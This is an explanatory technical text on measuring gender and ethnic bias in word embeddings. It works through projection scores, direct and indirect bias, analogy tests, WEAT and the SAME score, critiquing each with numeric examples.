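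To check the direction itself, Schröder and colleagues advise comparing the principal component with the difference vector of each pair, which would have exposed the two outlying pairs in BERT. They also suggest that one direction may not be enough if the pairs correlate only weakly with each other. Shuffled and random pairs are useful controls. It also helps to read the words at both ends of the direction, which takes about a minute and can reveal irrelevant ones, such as a baseball pitcher's name.

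Alternative lists taken from published papers are a weaker check than one might hope. Of the 18 papers that Antoniak and Mimno surveyed, seven took seeds from earlier work on bias, most often from the same few early papers. Lists from the same source can agree because they share words, so a researcher who wants an independent check has to write at least some new lists.

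## Scoring words by their projection

Once an analyst has a bias direction, scoring a word takes a single dot product. Bolukbasi and colleagues scale every word vector to length 1 and score a word w on the *she*–*he* direction as

score(w) = w · (she − he) / |she − he|

Both vectors in this product have length 1, so the projection and the cosine are the same number. It is positive for words on the *she* side and negative for words on the *he* side. (RIPA leaves the word vector unscaled.) Multiplying out the bracket gives

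score(w) = ( cos(w, she) − cos(w, he) ) / |she − he|

A word therefore scores zero when it is equally similar to both seed words, whether that similarity is high or low. *Nurse* is fairly close to both *woman* and *man*, since all three are words for people, but its score depends only on the difference between the two cosines.

The denominator depends only on the seed words and shrinks as they get closer together, so the same gap in cosine produces a larger score for closer seeds. *Woman* and *man* have a cosine of 0.77 in the Google News vectors, so their difference has length √(2 − 2 × 0.77), or about 0.68. A word whose cosine with *woman* is 0.05 higher than its cosine with *man* scores 0.05 / 0.68, or about 0.07. If the seeds were at right angles, their difference would have length 1.41, and the same word would score about 0.035.

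### Averaging over a list of words

To describe a whole embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues average over a set N of neutral words:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × the sum, over the words w in N, of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

Here g is the gender direction, and c is a number the analyst chooses to set how strict the measure is. Suppose four occupations have cosines of 0.3, −0.3, 0 and 0.1 with g.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
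|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | (0.3 − 0.3 + 0 + 0.1) / 4 | 0.025 |
| Direct bias, c = 1 | (0.3 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1) / 4 | 0.175 |
| Direct bias, c = 2 | (0.09 + 0.09 + 0 + 0.01) / 4 | 0.0475 |

In the signed mean, the two strongly gendered occupations cancel. Schröder and colleagues argue that a list should score zero only if every word in it is neutral, because a single biased word can do harm even when another word offsets it. The absolute value meets this requirement, provided that g represents the difference between the groups. However, it does not show which way the words lean. Cosines of 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0.1 would also give 0.175, although every gendered occupation in that list leans toward women.

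Raising c makes small cosines count for less relative to large ones. At c = 1 a word at 0.3 contributes three times as much as a word at 0.1, and at c = 2 nine times as much. The square of a unit vector's cosine with the gender direction g is also the share of its squared length that lies along g, so the last row of the table shows that this share is 4.75 per cent on average. The drop from 0.175 to 0.0475 is a change of scale and doesn't mean the occupations are less biased.

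The strictest setting is c = 0, which Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest for uses such as university admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. Every word with any component along g then counts as 1, and the four occupations score 0.75. This requires treating 0⁰ as 0, whereas most programming languages return 1. But almost every real word vector has some component along g, if only from noise, so at c = 0 nearly every embedding scores 1 and the measure is no use for comparing them.

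### Distances instead of cosines

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared vectors trained on text from different decades and used distances. They represented each group by the average of its word vectors, with 20 words for men and 20 for women. Their *relative norm distance* for a list M of neutral words is

the sum, over the words w in M, of ( |w − v₁| − |w − v₂| )

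where v₁ and v₂ are the averages for groups one and two. A positive result means that the words are closer to group *two*, which is easy to get backwards. Take v₁ = (−0.6, 0.8) for men, v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for women and a word at (0.8, 0.6). Its distances are 1.41 and 0.28, so it scores 1.13 and leans toward women. The sum grows with the number of words, so comparing lists of different lengths requires dividing by that number.

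For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so a word that is nearer by one measure is nearer by the other. When Garg and colleagues substituted cosines for distances, the two versions had correlations between 0.973 and 0.999 in eight comparisons. Most of this agreement follows from the algebra, so it shows that the choice of formula hardly matters but is not evidence that either formula measures stereotypes. The cosine version adds up w · (v₂ − v₁), which is again a projection onto the difference between two group averages.

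The distance version can have a shifted zero point. The average of different unit vectors has a length below 1, and it gets shorter as the words in the group become less alike. If the two averages have lengths 0.8 and 0.7 and the analyst doesn't rescale them, a word at right angles to both lies at distances of 1.28 and 1.22, so it counts as closer to the second group even though its cosine with each average is zero. The shift is similar for every word, so it affects rankings less than it affects claims that a word is neutral.

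Because the differences keep their signs, words that lean in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Garg and colleagues found that occupations were closer to men on average and that this average moved toward zero between the 1950s and the 1990s. The average could have moved because individual occupations became less gendered, or because more occupations came to lean toward women and offset the others.

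To score words against three ethnic groups, Garg and colleagues compared a word's distance to one group with its average distance to the other two. A word can then score highly for two groups at once. If its distances to the three groups are 1, 1 and 1.4, it scores 0.2 for each of the first two and −0.4 for the third. *Mason*, for example, was among the ten occupations most associated with Hispanic surnames and the ten most associated with white surnames.

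### Indirect bias between two neutral words

Two neutral words may also resemble each other because both lean toward the same gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this *indirect bias* and measure it with a score they write as β. They split each unit vector w into a part along the gender direction, (w · g)g, and a remainder w⊥ at right angles to it. Then

β(w, v) = ( w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|) ) / (w · v)

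The fraction inside the bracket is the cosine between the words after removing the gender component from each, so β is the proportion by which their similarity falls.

Take g = (1, 0, 0), w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64).

1. The similarity of the two words is w · v = 0.36 + 0.384 = 0.744.
2. Without their gender parts they are (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.48, 0.64), each of length 0.8, with a dot product of 0.384.
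3. The cosine of these remainders is 0.384 / 0.64 = 0.6.
4. β is (0.744 − 0.6) / 0.744, or about 0.19.

The gender coordinates supply 0.36 of the 0.744, which is 48 per cent of the similarity, not 19 per cent. β is lower because the formula scales the remainders back up to length 1, which strengthens whatever similarity they have left. β can also be negative, because if only one of two words has a gender component, removing it can bring them closer together.

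Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrated β with *softball* and *football*. They projected occupations onto the difference between these two words, and the five nearest the *softball* end were *pitcher*, *bookkeeper*, *receptionist*, *registered nurse* and *waitress*. The β with *softball* was −1 per cent for *pitcher*, which is a position in the sport, and 67 per cent for *receptionist*, which has no such connection. The other three scored between 20 and 35 per cent. They conclude that gender bias largely explains why words like these are close to *softball*. That fits *receptionist*, but most of the similarity between *waitress* and *softball* remains without the gender component, because its β is 35 per cent.

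Even the 67 per cent needs care, because β divides by w · v, the overall similarity of the two words. If two words each have a gender component of 0.2, β is about 0.10 when their overall similarity is 0.3, but about 0.79 when it is 0.05. *Receptionist* and *softball* are presumably not very similar, so modest gender components in the same direction would be enough to produce a high percentage.

The score β becomes unstable as w · v approaches zero. With w and g as in the worked example, let v have a gender component of 0.6 and a second coordinate of −0.4. Then w · v is 0.04 and β is 13.5. Moving the second coordinate to −0.5 changes w · v to −0.04 and β to about −14.6. Many pairs of unrelated words have cosines near zero, so a few enormous values would dominate an average of β over all pairs in a vocabulary.

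Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, computed β only between a word and its 100 nearest neighbours. They chose 100 to save computing time, but the limit also keeps the denominator away from zero, because nearest neighbours normally have high cosines. For each word they find the share of neighbours whose β exceeds a threshold. They call the weighted average of these shares over words the Gender-based Illicit Proximity Estimate (GIPE). For GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, GIPE was 0.115 with a threshold of 0.03, 0.038 with 0.05 and 0.015 with 0.07. The threshold can also change which embedding looks better. Of two versions of GloVe modified to reduce gender bias, one had the lower GIPE at 0.03 and the other at 0.05. No one has independently measured how much of a similarity is due to gender, so there is no evidence for which threshold is right.

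### What a direct bias of 0.08 means

Bolukbasi and colleagues report a direct bias of 0.08 at c = 1 for 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, and they take this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial component along the gender direction. But 0.08 is the cosine of about 85 degrees, nearly a right angle. The average also doesn't show how many words contribute to it. Every occupation could have a cosine of 0.08, or a quarter of them could have 0.32 and the rest zero.

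One way to judge the figure is to work out what words with no connection to gender would score. Suppose their vectors point in random directions, all equally likely, in a space of d dimensions. Turn the axes so that g is the first one. The cosine of a unit vector with g is then just its first coordinate. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. When d is large, the coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d, and the average absolute value of such a curve is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected direct bias of random vectors is therefore about

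√( 2 / (πd) )

The random baseline is 0.046 in 300 dimensions and 0.08 in 100. The Google News vectors have 300 dimensions, so their score of 0.08 is about 1.7 times the baseline. With 327 words, the sampling error in the baseline is only about 0.002, so chance alone would almost never produce 0.08 under these assumptions. But occupations unrelated to gender would still score more than half as much on average. In 100 dimensions, a score of 0.08 would equal the baseline, so it would not be evidence of bias.

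The main weakness of this baseline is that it assumes embeddings spread evenly in all directions, and real ones don't. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.13 between random words, while an even spread would give zero. They also found a standard deviation of 0.09 for cosines between random word differences, while an even spread in 300 dimensions would give 0.058. If the cosines between occupations and an arbitrary direction also have a standard deviation of 0.09, the baseline rises to about 0.07, and the direct bias of 0.08 is barely above it. This comparison is rough because direct bias compares a word with a difference, not two differences. Scoring the same occupations along many directions built from random word pairs in the same embedding would give a better baseline.

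Individual projections can be informative even when the direct bias is close to the baseline. The occupations' order by projection correlates with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each one is, but averaging absolute values discards this order.

### Comparing embeddings of different sizes

The random baseline shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, and so do measured scores. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained skip-gram vectors with different numbers of dimensions on the same 23,000 Wikipedia articles. As they added dimensions, the bias scores of professions moved toward zero, and the average absolute cosine between 1,000 random pairs of words fell too. They therefore attribute the decline to how cosines behave in high-dimensional spaces, not to a real loss of bias. They describe the decline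 in direct bias as exponential, whereas the random baseline falls more slowly, halving each time the number of dimensions quadruples.

In the embeddings they examined, direct bias varied more with training settings, especially the number of dimensions, than with the choice of corpus. The number of dimensions sometimes even determined whether Twitter or Wikipedia text appeared more biased. A raw direct bias score therefore depends on the training settings as well as the corpus, so ranking corpora requires training every embedding in the same way.

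The ranking of professions within an embedding was much more stable. Mirzaev and colleagues found that it stayed similar across embeddings with at least 128 dimensions, but not across smaller ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.81 between the projections of occupations in the Google News vectors and in GloVe vectors trained on web pages. Saying that *nurse* leans further toward women than *librarian* in both embeddings is therefore safer than saying that one embedding is more biased than the other.

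Even when two embeddings have the same number of dimensions, a difference in their average scores may come from the choice of words. Mirzaev and colleagues tested this by repeatedly resampling the seed words and neutral words for 200-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on different Reddit forums. The politics forum had a higher average score than the pictures forum, but the difference was well within the variation from the choice of words (p > 0.5). The programming forum scored higher than the politics forum by a margin that resampling did not explain (p < 0.001).

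In *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019) measured a direct bias of 0.03 for professions in ELMo, a model that computes contextual embeddings. They compared this with the 0.08 for word2vec and concluded that the gender component is smaller in contextual embeddings. But random vectors in about 700 dimensions would also score 0.03, so the comparison means little without a baseline for each model. The procedures also differed, because Basta and colleagues left out sentences that contained both a profession and one of their gendered seed words. Another of their tests found more bias in ELMo than in word2vec. In that test, the correlation between a profession's bias and the stereotypes of its nearest neighbours was 0.89 for ELMo and 0.77 for word2vec.

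Schröder and colleagues classify direct bias as "magnitude-comparable" between embeddings, meaning only that its highest and lowest possible values, 1 and 0, don't depend on the seed words. They present this as a necessary condition for comparing scores, but it doesn't make a score of 0.08 mean the same thing in 100 dimensions as in 300.

### Analogies as evidence

The best-known evidence of bias in word vectors consists of analogies, not scores. Bolukbasi and colleagues generated theirs by searching for pairs of words x and y that relate to each other as *she* relates to *he*. A pair's score is

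cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The distance limit requires x and y to have a cosine of at least 0.5. Without this limit, the best partner for almost any word would be a strongly gendered one such as *her*. The score is a cosine, and it equals the projection of x minus the projection of y, divided by the distance between x and y. A pair can therefore rank highly because its words differ a lot in gender or because they differ in little else.

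Of the top 150 pairs, 72 were judged appropriate by at least five of the ten crowd workers, such as *queen*–*king*. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that 29 pairs reflected a gender stereotype, such as *sewing*–*carpentry*, using the same five-vote cut-off. However, their list of ratings contains 38 pairs with at least five stereotype votes and 29 with at least six. The instructions may also have influenced the ratings, because they included "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman" as an example of a stereotype. *Midwife*–*doctor* received all ten stereotype votes, and *nurse*–*surgeon* received nine.

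Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, object to the more common kind of analogy, in which a program finds a fourth word but is not allowed to return any of the three it was given. When they removed this restriction, the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" changed from *homemaker* to *computer programmer*, and the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from *nurse* to *doctor*. They argue it is unfair to call an embedding biased for not returning *doctor* if the program could not have returned it.

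The formula behind these programs explains the change. For "man is to doctor as woman is to X", it picks the word with the highest value of

cos(X, woman) − cos(X, man) + cos(X, doctor)

The first two terms are the gender projection before division by the distance between the seeds. The last is similarity to *doctor*, which is 1 for *doctor* itself. A word whose cosine with *doctor* is 0.6 can outscore *doctor* only if its cosine with *woman* minus its cosine with *man* is more than 0.4 larger than the same difference for *doctor*, which is a large margin. So *doctor* will usually score highest if the program allows it as an answer, even when it is closer to *man* than to *woman*.

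For the same reason, the unrestricted answer doesn't show that an embedding is unbiased. On a standard test of analogies with known answers, lifting the restriction reduced accuracy from 74 to 21 per cent, mostly because the program gave answers like "man is to king as woman is to king". Nissim and colleagues don't dispute that word vectors contain human biases, but they conclude that analogies are a poor way to detect them. A projection avoids the problem because the analyst can score *doctor* directly and zero is a possible result.

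The pair generator of Bolukbasi and colleagues is less open to this objection, since it doesn't have to find a different counterpart for every word. It still cannot return *doctor*–*doctor*, because the difference between a word and itself has no direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues obtained the famous *homemaker* analogy with the standard formula, not with the generator. The generator's vocabulary, which they drew from the 50,000 most frequent entries, did not include *computer programmer*.

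Nissim and colleagues also used the generator to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" with different vocabulary sizes (originally 50,000 words) and different limits on the distance between "doctor" and the answer (originally 1.0).

| Distance limit | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
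| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse_midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse_midwife |

The same vectors produce *nurse*, which looks like a stereotype, and *doctors*, which does not. *Gynecologist* is harder to classify, because it may reflect an assumption about which kind of doctor a woman becomes or the fact that gynecologists treat women. The second reading is plausible because the standard formula completes "man is to doctor as dog is to what?" with *veterinarian*, a doctor who treats dogs.

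Choosing which answers to publish adds another source of error. Nissim and colleagues examined a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues that reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini and colleagues had accidentally entered the query the wrong way round, so the program had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". A later version corrected the queries, but some of the answers it reported came from below the top of the program's list. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the analogies in the third version, one reported word ranked 7,172nd on average.

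A test with fixed answers removes this freedom. Kumar and colleagues used SemBias, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2018. Each of its 440 questions offers four word pairs: one gendered by definition, one based on a stereotype (such as *manager*–*secretary*) and two unrelated to gender. The program picks the pair whose difference is most nearly parallel to *he* minus *she*. With ordinary GloVe vectors, it picked the definitional pair 80.2 per cent of the time, the stereotypical pair 10.9 per cent and one of the two unrelated pairs 8.9 per cent. It picked the stereotypical pair more than twice as often as it picked each unrelated pair on average. This is evidence of a stereotype, and it doesn't depend on anyone's selection of examples. But the evidence is weaker than it would be from 440 independent questions, because they combine only 20 stereotypical pairs with 22 definitional ones, and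 a few of those 20 could account for most of the result.

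## The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is modelled on a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants in an IAT use two keys to sort words into categories as fast as they can. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, and insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, flowers and insects swap keys. Most people respond faster in the first arrangement, which psychologists take as a sign that people associate flowers with pleasantness.

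Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted this design to word vectors in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They replaced response time with cosine similarity, so a high cosine between two words corresponds to a fast response.

### How the test works

The analyst supplies four lists of words. Two equal-length lists, X and Y, contain *target words*, such as words for mathematics and words for the arts. The other two, A and B, contain *attribute words*, such as male and female terms. The calculation has three steps.

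1. Score each target word w by its average cosine with A minus its average cosine with B: s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b).
2. Compute the *effect size* d. This is the mean score of X minus the mean score of Y, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words together.
3. Run a *permutation test*. Add up the scores in X and subtract the scores in Y. Then divide the same target words into two equal halves in every possible way and repeat the sum for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a larger result than the real one.

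Suppose *algebra* and *geometry* score 0.10 and 0.06, and *poetry* and *dance* score −0.02 and −0.06. The means are 0.08 and −0.04, a difference of 0.12. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.063, which gives an effect size of 1.90. Four words can be divided into two labelled pairs in six ways, and none gives a larger difference than the real division, so the p-value is 0.

That zero is misleading, because a random division would reproduce the real one a sixth of the time. Caliskan and colleagues describe the p-value as the probability of "the observed (or greater) difference", which would be 1/6 here, but their formula counts only greater differences. Counting equal differences hardly matters for long lists, but it decides the result for very short ones. Their description also has the test permuting the attribute words, while the formula permutes the target words.

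### The ten original tests

Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from published psychological studies, which kept them from choosing words that suited their hypothesis. They used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, then repeated the tests on the Google News word2vec vectors. The table gives the effect sizes.

| Target words (X – Y) | Attribute words (A – B) | Words per target set (GloVe) | IAT | GloVe | word2vec |
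|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers – insects | Pleasant – unpleasant | 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments – weapons | Pleasant – unpleasant | 25 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American – African American names | Pleasant – unpleasant | 32 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant – unpleasant | 16 | none | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant – unpleasant (shorter lists) | 16 | none | 1.28 | 0.72 |
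| Male – female names | Career – family | 8 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics – arts | Male – female terms | 8 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science – arts | Male – female terms | 8 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental – physical disease | Temporary – permanent | 6 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young – old people's names | Pleasant – unpleasant | 8 | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

All ten GloVe results point in the predicted direction, with p-values below 0.02. With word2vec, only the test on young and old people's names failed. Caliskan and colleagues note that this test has few target words, which are relatively rare in the news text. Three of the ten tests concern the same two ethnic groups and two use nearly the same arts words, so they amount to fewer than ten independent successes. Even so, chance would rarely produce such a consistent pattern.

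A higher WEAT figure in the table doesn't show that web text is more stereotyped than people are, because the standard deviation in an IAT comes from people's response times, while in WEAT it comes from differences between words. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), compared WEAT to measuring the average association of everyone who wrote the text, with no way to observe how those people differ.

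The WEAT and the IAT may also measure different kinds of association. Psychologists designed the IAT to detect associations that people don't express openly, but writers also state their opinions deliberately. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) therefore describes a WEAT score as a joint effect of explicit and implicit bias, and a high score can't show which produced it.

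The names in two of the race tests come from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview. Caliskan and colleagues found that the vectors of the European American names were also closer to pleasant words, and they offer this as further evidence that implicit bias helps explain the employers' behaviour. Their result concerns association in web text, while the harm occurred in the field experiment. A link between the two is plausible, but WEAT does not test it.

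### WEAT as a projection

Caliskan and colleagues say that their method, unlike that of Bolukbasi and colleagues, needs no algebraic formulation of bias. But the averages in the formula define a bias direction, even though the analyst never computes it.

Write u for the vector of w scaled to length 1, and â and b̂ for the averages of the scaled vectors in A and B. An average of dot products with u is the dot product of u with the average, which yields the formula given earlier:

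s(w) = u · â − u · b̂ = u · (â − b̂)

Since u has length 1, this equals

s(w) = cos(w, â − b̂) × |â − b̂|

A word's score is therefore its cosine with the difference between the two average attribute vectors, multiplied by the length of that difference. In the effect size, this length multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation in the denominator, so it cancels. WEAT therefore compares two lists of words by their projections onto a single direction.

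WEAT therefore assumes, like other projection measures, that the contrast has two sides and that one direction can represent it. It uses the difference between the groups' averages directly, so it avoids the problem of a principal component that points away from that difference. But this difference can be computed for any two word lists, even lists that share words or have little to do with the intended groups.

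The direction represents the social groups in some tests but not in others. The mathematics test scores subjects along a direction from female to male terms, while the race tests score names along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant words. Swapping the target and attribute words does not change the difference between the means, because that difference equals (x̂ − ŷ) · (â − b̂), where x̂ and ŷ are the averages of the scaled target vectors. But the standard deviation would then come from different words, so the effect size and the p-value could change.

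### What moves the effect size

Let D be the difference between the mean scores of the two target sets, and let v be the average variance within the sets. For sets of equal size, the variance of all the scores together is v + D²/4, so

d = D / √(v + D²/4)

When the words within each set have identical scores, v is zero and d is exactly 2 or −2, however small D is. Schröder and colleagues prove that these are the limits. (Software that calculates the standard deviation by dividing by n − 1 has lower limits, such as ±1.94 for two sets of eight words.)

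The scale is compressed near the top. When the sets are two within-set standard deviations apart, d is 1.41; at four it is 1.79, and at six it is 1.90. The career–family score of 1.81 is about 1.5 times the science–arts score of 1.24, but the separation in within-set standard deviations is 2.7 times as large.

The effect size d doesn't measure how strongly the words are associated with the attributes. If every word in X scores 0.30 and every word in Y scores 0.29, d is 2, even though all the words are associated with the same attributes almost equally strongly. The effect size can also fall as the association grows.

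| | Scores in X | Scores in Y | Difference of means | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First embedding | 0.05, 0.05 | −0.05, −0.05 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Second embedding | 0.30, 0.06 | −0.06, −0.30 | 0.36 | 1.66 |

Every word in the second embedding is more strongly associated in the stereotyped direction, but the effect size is lower because the words in each set differ more from one another.

Schröder and colleagues tested two selections of job titles in DistilBERT, a small language model. The scores of stereotypically male and female jobs were clearly separate with the first selection and only almost separate with the second, yet the effect size was higher for the second.

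An example in an earlier paper by Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), is less convincing. They compared *footballer* and *bishop* with *hairdresser* and *sociologist* in BERT and obtained an effect size of 1.73. When they replaced *bishop* with *lawmaker* and *sociologist* with *nurse*, which they describe as more strongly stereotyped based on the words' individual scores, the effect size fell to almost exactly zero. Greater variance can't explain this, because the effect size can't fall below 1.15 when both words in X score higher than both words in Y. A value near zero requires the two sets to have nearly equal means, so either the description of the words or the reported figure must be wrong.

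### Doors and curtains

Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that when each target set contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2. The test divides the difference between the two words' scores by their standard deviation, which is half the distance between the scores. The paper's example used *door* and *curtain* as targets, with one attribute word on each side.

| Attribute words | Difference in scores | Effect size | p-value | Reported outcome |
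|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine – feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | *door* more male |
| girlish – boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| woman – man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | *door* more female |

"Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations" concludes that an analyst can choose attribute words to make almost any word look more male or more female than another, "with high statistical significance".

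The significance comes from the strict inequality in the p-value formula, which counts only divisions that give a larger difference than the real one. Two words can be divided into two labelled sets in only two ways, with *door* in X or with *curtain* in X. For *masculine*–*feminine* these give 0.021 and −0.021. Neither is larger than the real difference of 0.021, so the p-value is 0. When the real difference is negative, the other division gives a larger one and the p-value is 0.5. Short of a tie, the formula can return no other values. If the test also counted divisions that equal the real result, as Caliskan and colleagues' prose implies, the p-values would be 0.5 and 1, and no result would be significant.

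The problem is negligible with longer lists. Four of the original tests use two sets of eight words, which can be divided in 12,870 ways, so counting ties adds only 0.00008 to the p-value. An analyst needs at least three words per set to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, because three words per set give 20 divisions and a smallest possible p-value of 1/20.

The reversal of direction is a sounder objection. *Door* is more male than *curtain* according to *masculine* and *feminine*, and more female according to *woman* and *man*. This is the same dependence on seed words that affects other projection scores, and using several attribute words on each side reduces it without removing it. (Ethayarajh and colleagues also object that WEAT implicitly requires the attribute words to be equally frequent.)

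### What the p-value tests

*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) cautions that a large effect size does not guarantee greater statistical significance. How the two are related depends on the length of the lists. If one divides the target words at random into two sets of m words, d has an average of zero and a standard deviation of exactly

2 / √(2m − 1)

whatever the vectors are. This is 0.89 for three words per set, 0.52 for eight and 0.29 for 25. An effect size of 1 is therefore unremarkable with three words per set and very unlikely to arise from random division with 25.

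The formula reproduces the published p-values closely. The mathematics–arts effect of 1.06 is 2.05 standard deviations from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.020 on a bell curve. Caliskan and colleagues report 0.018. The effect size and the number of words therefore approximately determine the p-value, so it isn't separate evidence.

The test also has a weak null hypothesis, that the division into X and Y is no different from a random division of the same words. Words in a category have similar vectors, so the null hypothesis is often false for reasons unrelated to the attributes. As an extreme case, suppose all mathematics words share one vector and all arts words share another. Then almost *any* direction, even one built from words for furniture or weather, separates the two sets perfectly, with an effect size of 2 or −2. For half of these directions, the effect is positive and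 has the smallest possible p-value.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree with real categories, which are looser. A significant result shows that the sets differ along the chosen direction, but not that they differ more along it than along an irrelevant one. An analyst could check this by repeating the test with many pairs of random attribute sets and seeing where the real effect size ranks among the results. Irrelevant directions should favour the stereotype only about half the time, so the fact that the original tests consistently favoured it is better evidence than their tiny p-values.

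Ethayarajh and colleagues also object that the permutation test treats the vectors as exact. Vectors reproduce rare co-occurrences less accurately, so whether an association between two words is spurious depends on how often they occur together in the training text. The test ignores these counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues call its notion of statistical significance "disingenuous" and attach none to their own measure, RIPA. That criticism is too strong if one wants to know only whether two lists differ in a given embedding, but the p-value can't show whether the difference would persist after retraining on another sample of text.

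### Comparability and trustworthiness

Schröder and colleagues propose two requirements for a bias score. It should be *magnitude-comparable*, as direct bias is, meaning its maximum and minimum don't depend on the attribute words. It should also be *unbiased-trustworthy*, meaning it gives the value for "no bias" exactly when every tested word is, on average, equally similar to all the groups.

| Score | Comparable | Trustworthy |
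|---|---|---|
| WEAT, score of one word | no | yes |
| WEAT, effect size | yes | no |
| Direct bias | yes | no |

A word's score can't exceed |â − b̂|, which is 0.68 for the single pair *woman* and *man* in the Google News vectors. In an embedding where these two words were more alike, the maximum would be lower, so the same score would mean a closer alignment with the direction. The score is trustworthy because it is zero exactly when the word's average cosines with the two groups are equal.

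To show that the problem arises in practice, Schröder and colleagues measured the length for 25 gender pairs in ten language models and reported values from 0.198 for DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 for XLNet. The XLNet value can't be the quantity in their theorem, because two averages of vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart. They presumably left the vectors unscaled, at least for that model, so the range exaggerates how much the limits of the WEAT score vary.

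The effect size, d, has fixed limits of −2 and 2, but it can be zero even when the words are biased. Suppose the words in X score 0.2 and −0.1, and so do the words in Y. The means are equal, so d is zero, although every word leans toward one group or the other. If all the words have the same score, d is undefined because the standard deviation is zero. This happens whether the words are all neutral or all lean equally toward men.

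Direct bias does not meet the second requirement because its direction may come from a principal component unrelated to the difference between the groups. It would meet the requirement if its direction were the difference between the groups' averages.

WEAT may not need to be trustworthy in this sense, because it tests a hypothesis about a *difference*, for example that mathematics is more strongly associated with men than the arts are. If both are equally associated with men, the hypothesis is false and the correct score is zero. Likewise, a test of whether men are taller than women should find no effect if their average heights are equal, even if individuals differ in height. The requirement also makes little sense for some of the original tests, since nobody expects *rose* or *maggot* to be equally close to pleasant and unpleasant words.

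The requirement is reasonable for a different task, certifying that an embedding has no gender bias or ranking several embeddings. Researchers have often used WEAT for this, for instance to judge whether an attempt to remove bias worked. A low effect size is weak evidence of success, because it can result from mixed-up target sets, greater variance within them, or stereotypes the word lists don't cover. Schröder and colleagues accept the narrower use, writing that WEAT can show that a specific stereotype is present when the effect size is high and the p-value low, but that a low effect size means little.

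### SAME

Their own replacement, *Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings* (SAME), satisfies both requirements. For two groups, it divides the WEAT score of a word by |â − b̂|, which gives cos(w, â − b̂), and then averages the absolute values over the neutral words. This is direct bias with c = 1 and a direction taken from the difference of averages instead of PCA.

For more than two groups, SAME takes one group as a reference and subtracts its average from each other group's average. It then makes these differences perpendicular by subtracting from each one its components along the earlier directions and scaling the result to length 1. A word's score is the square root of the sum of its squared cosines with these directions. The choice of reference group changes the individual cosines but not the score, because the differences span the same space whichever group is the reference.

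The total SAME score depends on the number of groups. In 300 dimensions, the random baseline doubles from 0.046 for two groups to about 0.092 for four. A higher score for ethnicity than for gender may therefore reflect only a larger number of groups.

Schröder and colleagues also define two other scores. *Skew* is the signed mean of the word scores and shows whether the list as a whole leans toward one group. *Stereotype* is the standard deviation of the word scores and shows how much the words differ in their lean. A list of occupations that all lean equally toward men has a high skew and a stereotype score of zero. The printed formula for stereotype divides by the number of words outside the square root, which would make the score shrink as the list grows.

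To test the scores against a known bias, researchers trained 330 versions of BERT on sentences about 258 occupations, setting the probability that each occupation appeared with a male or female pronoun. They then compared each occupation's bias score with that probability. The average R², the share of variance the two had in common, was around 0.4 for SAME and WEAT, around 0.1 for direct bias and around 0 for mean average cosine, a score for several groups. SAME and WEAT have the same R² because their word scores differ only by a constant factor.

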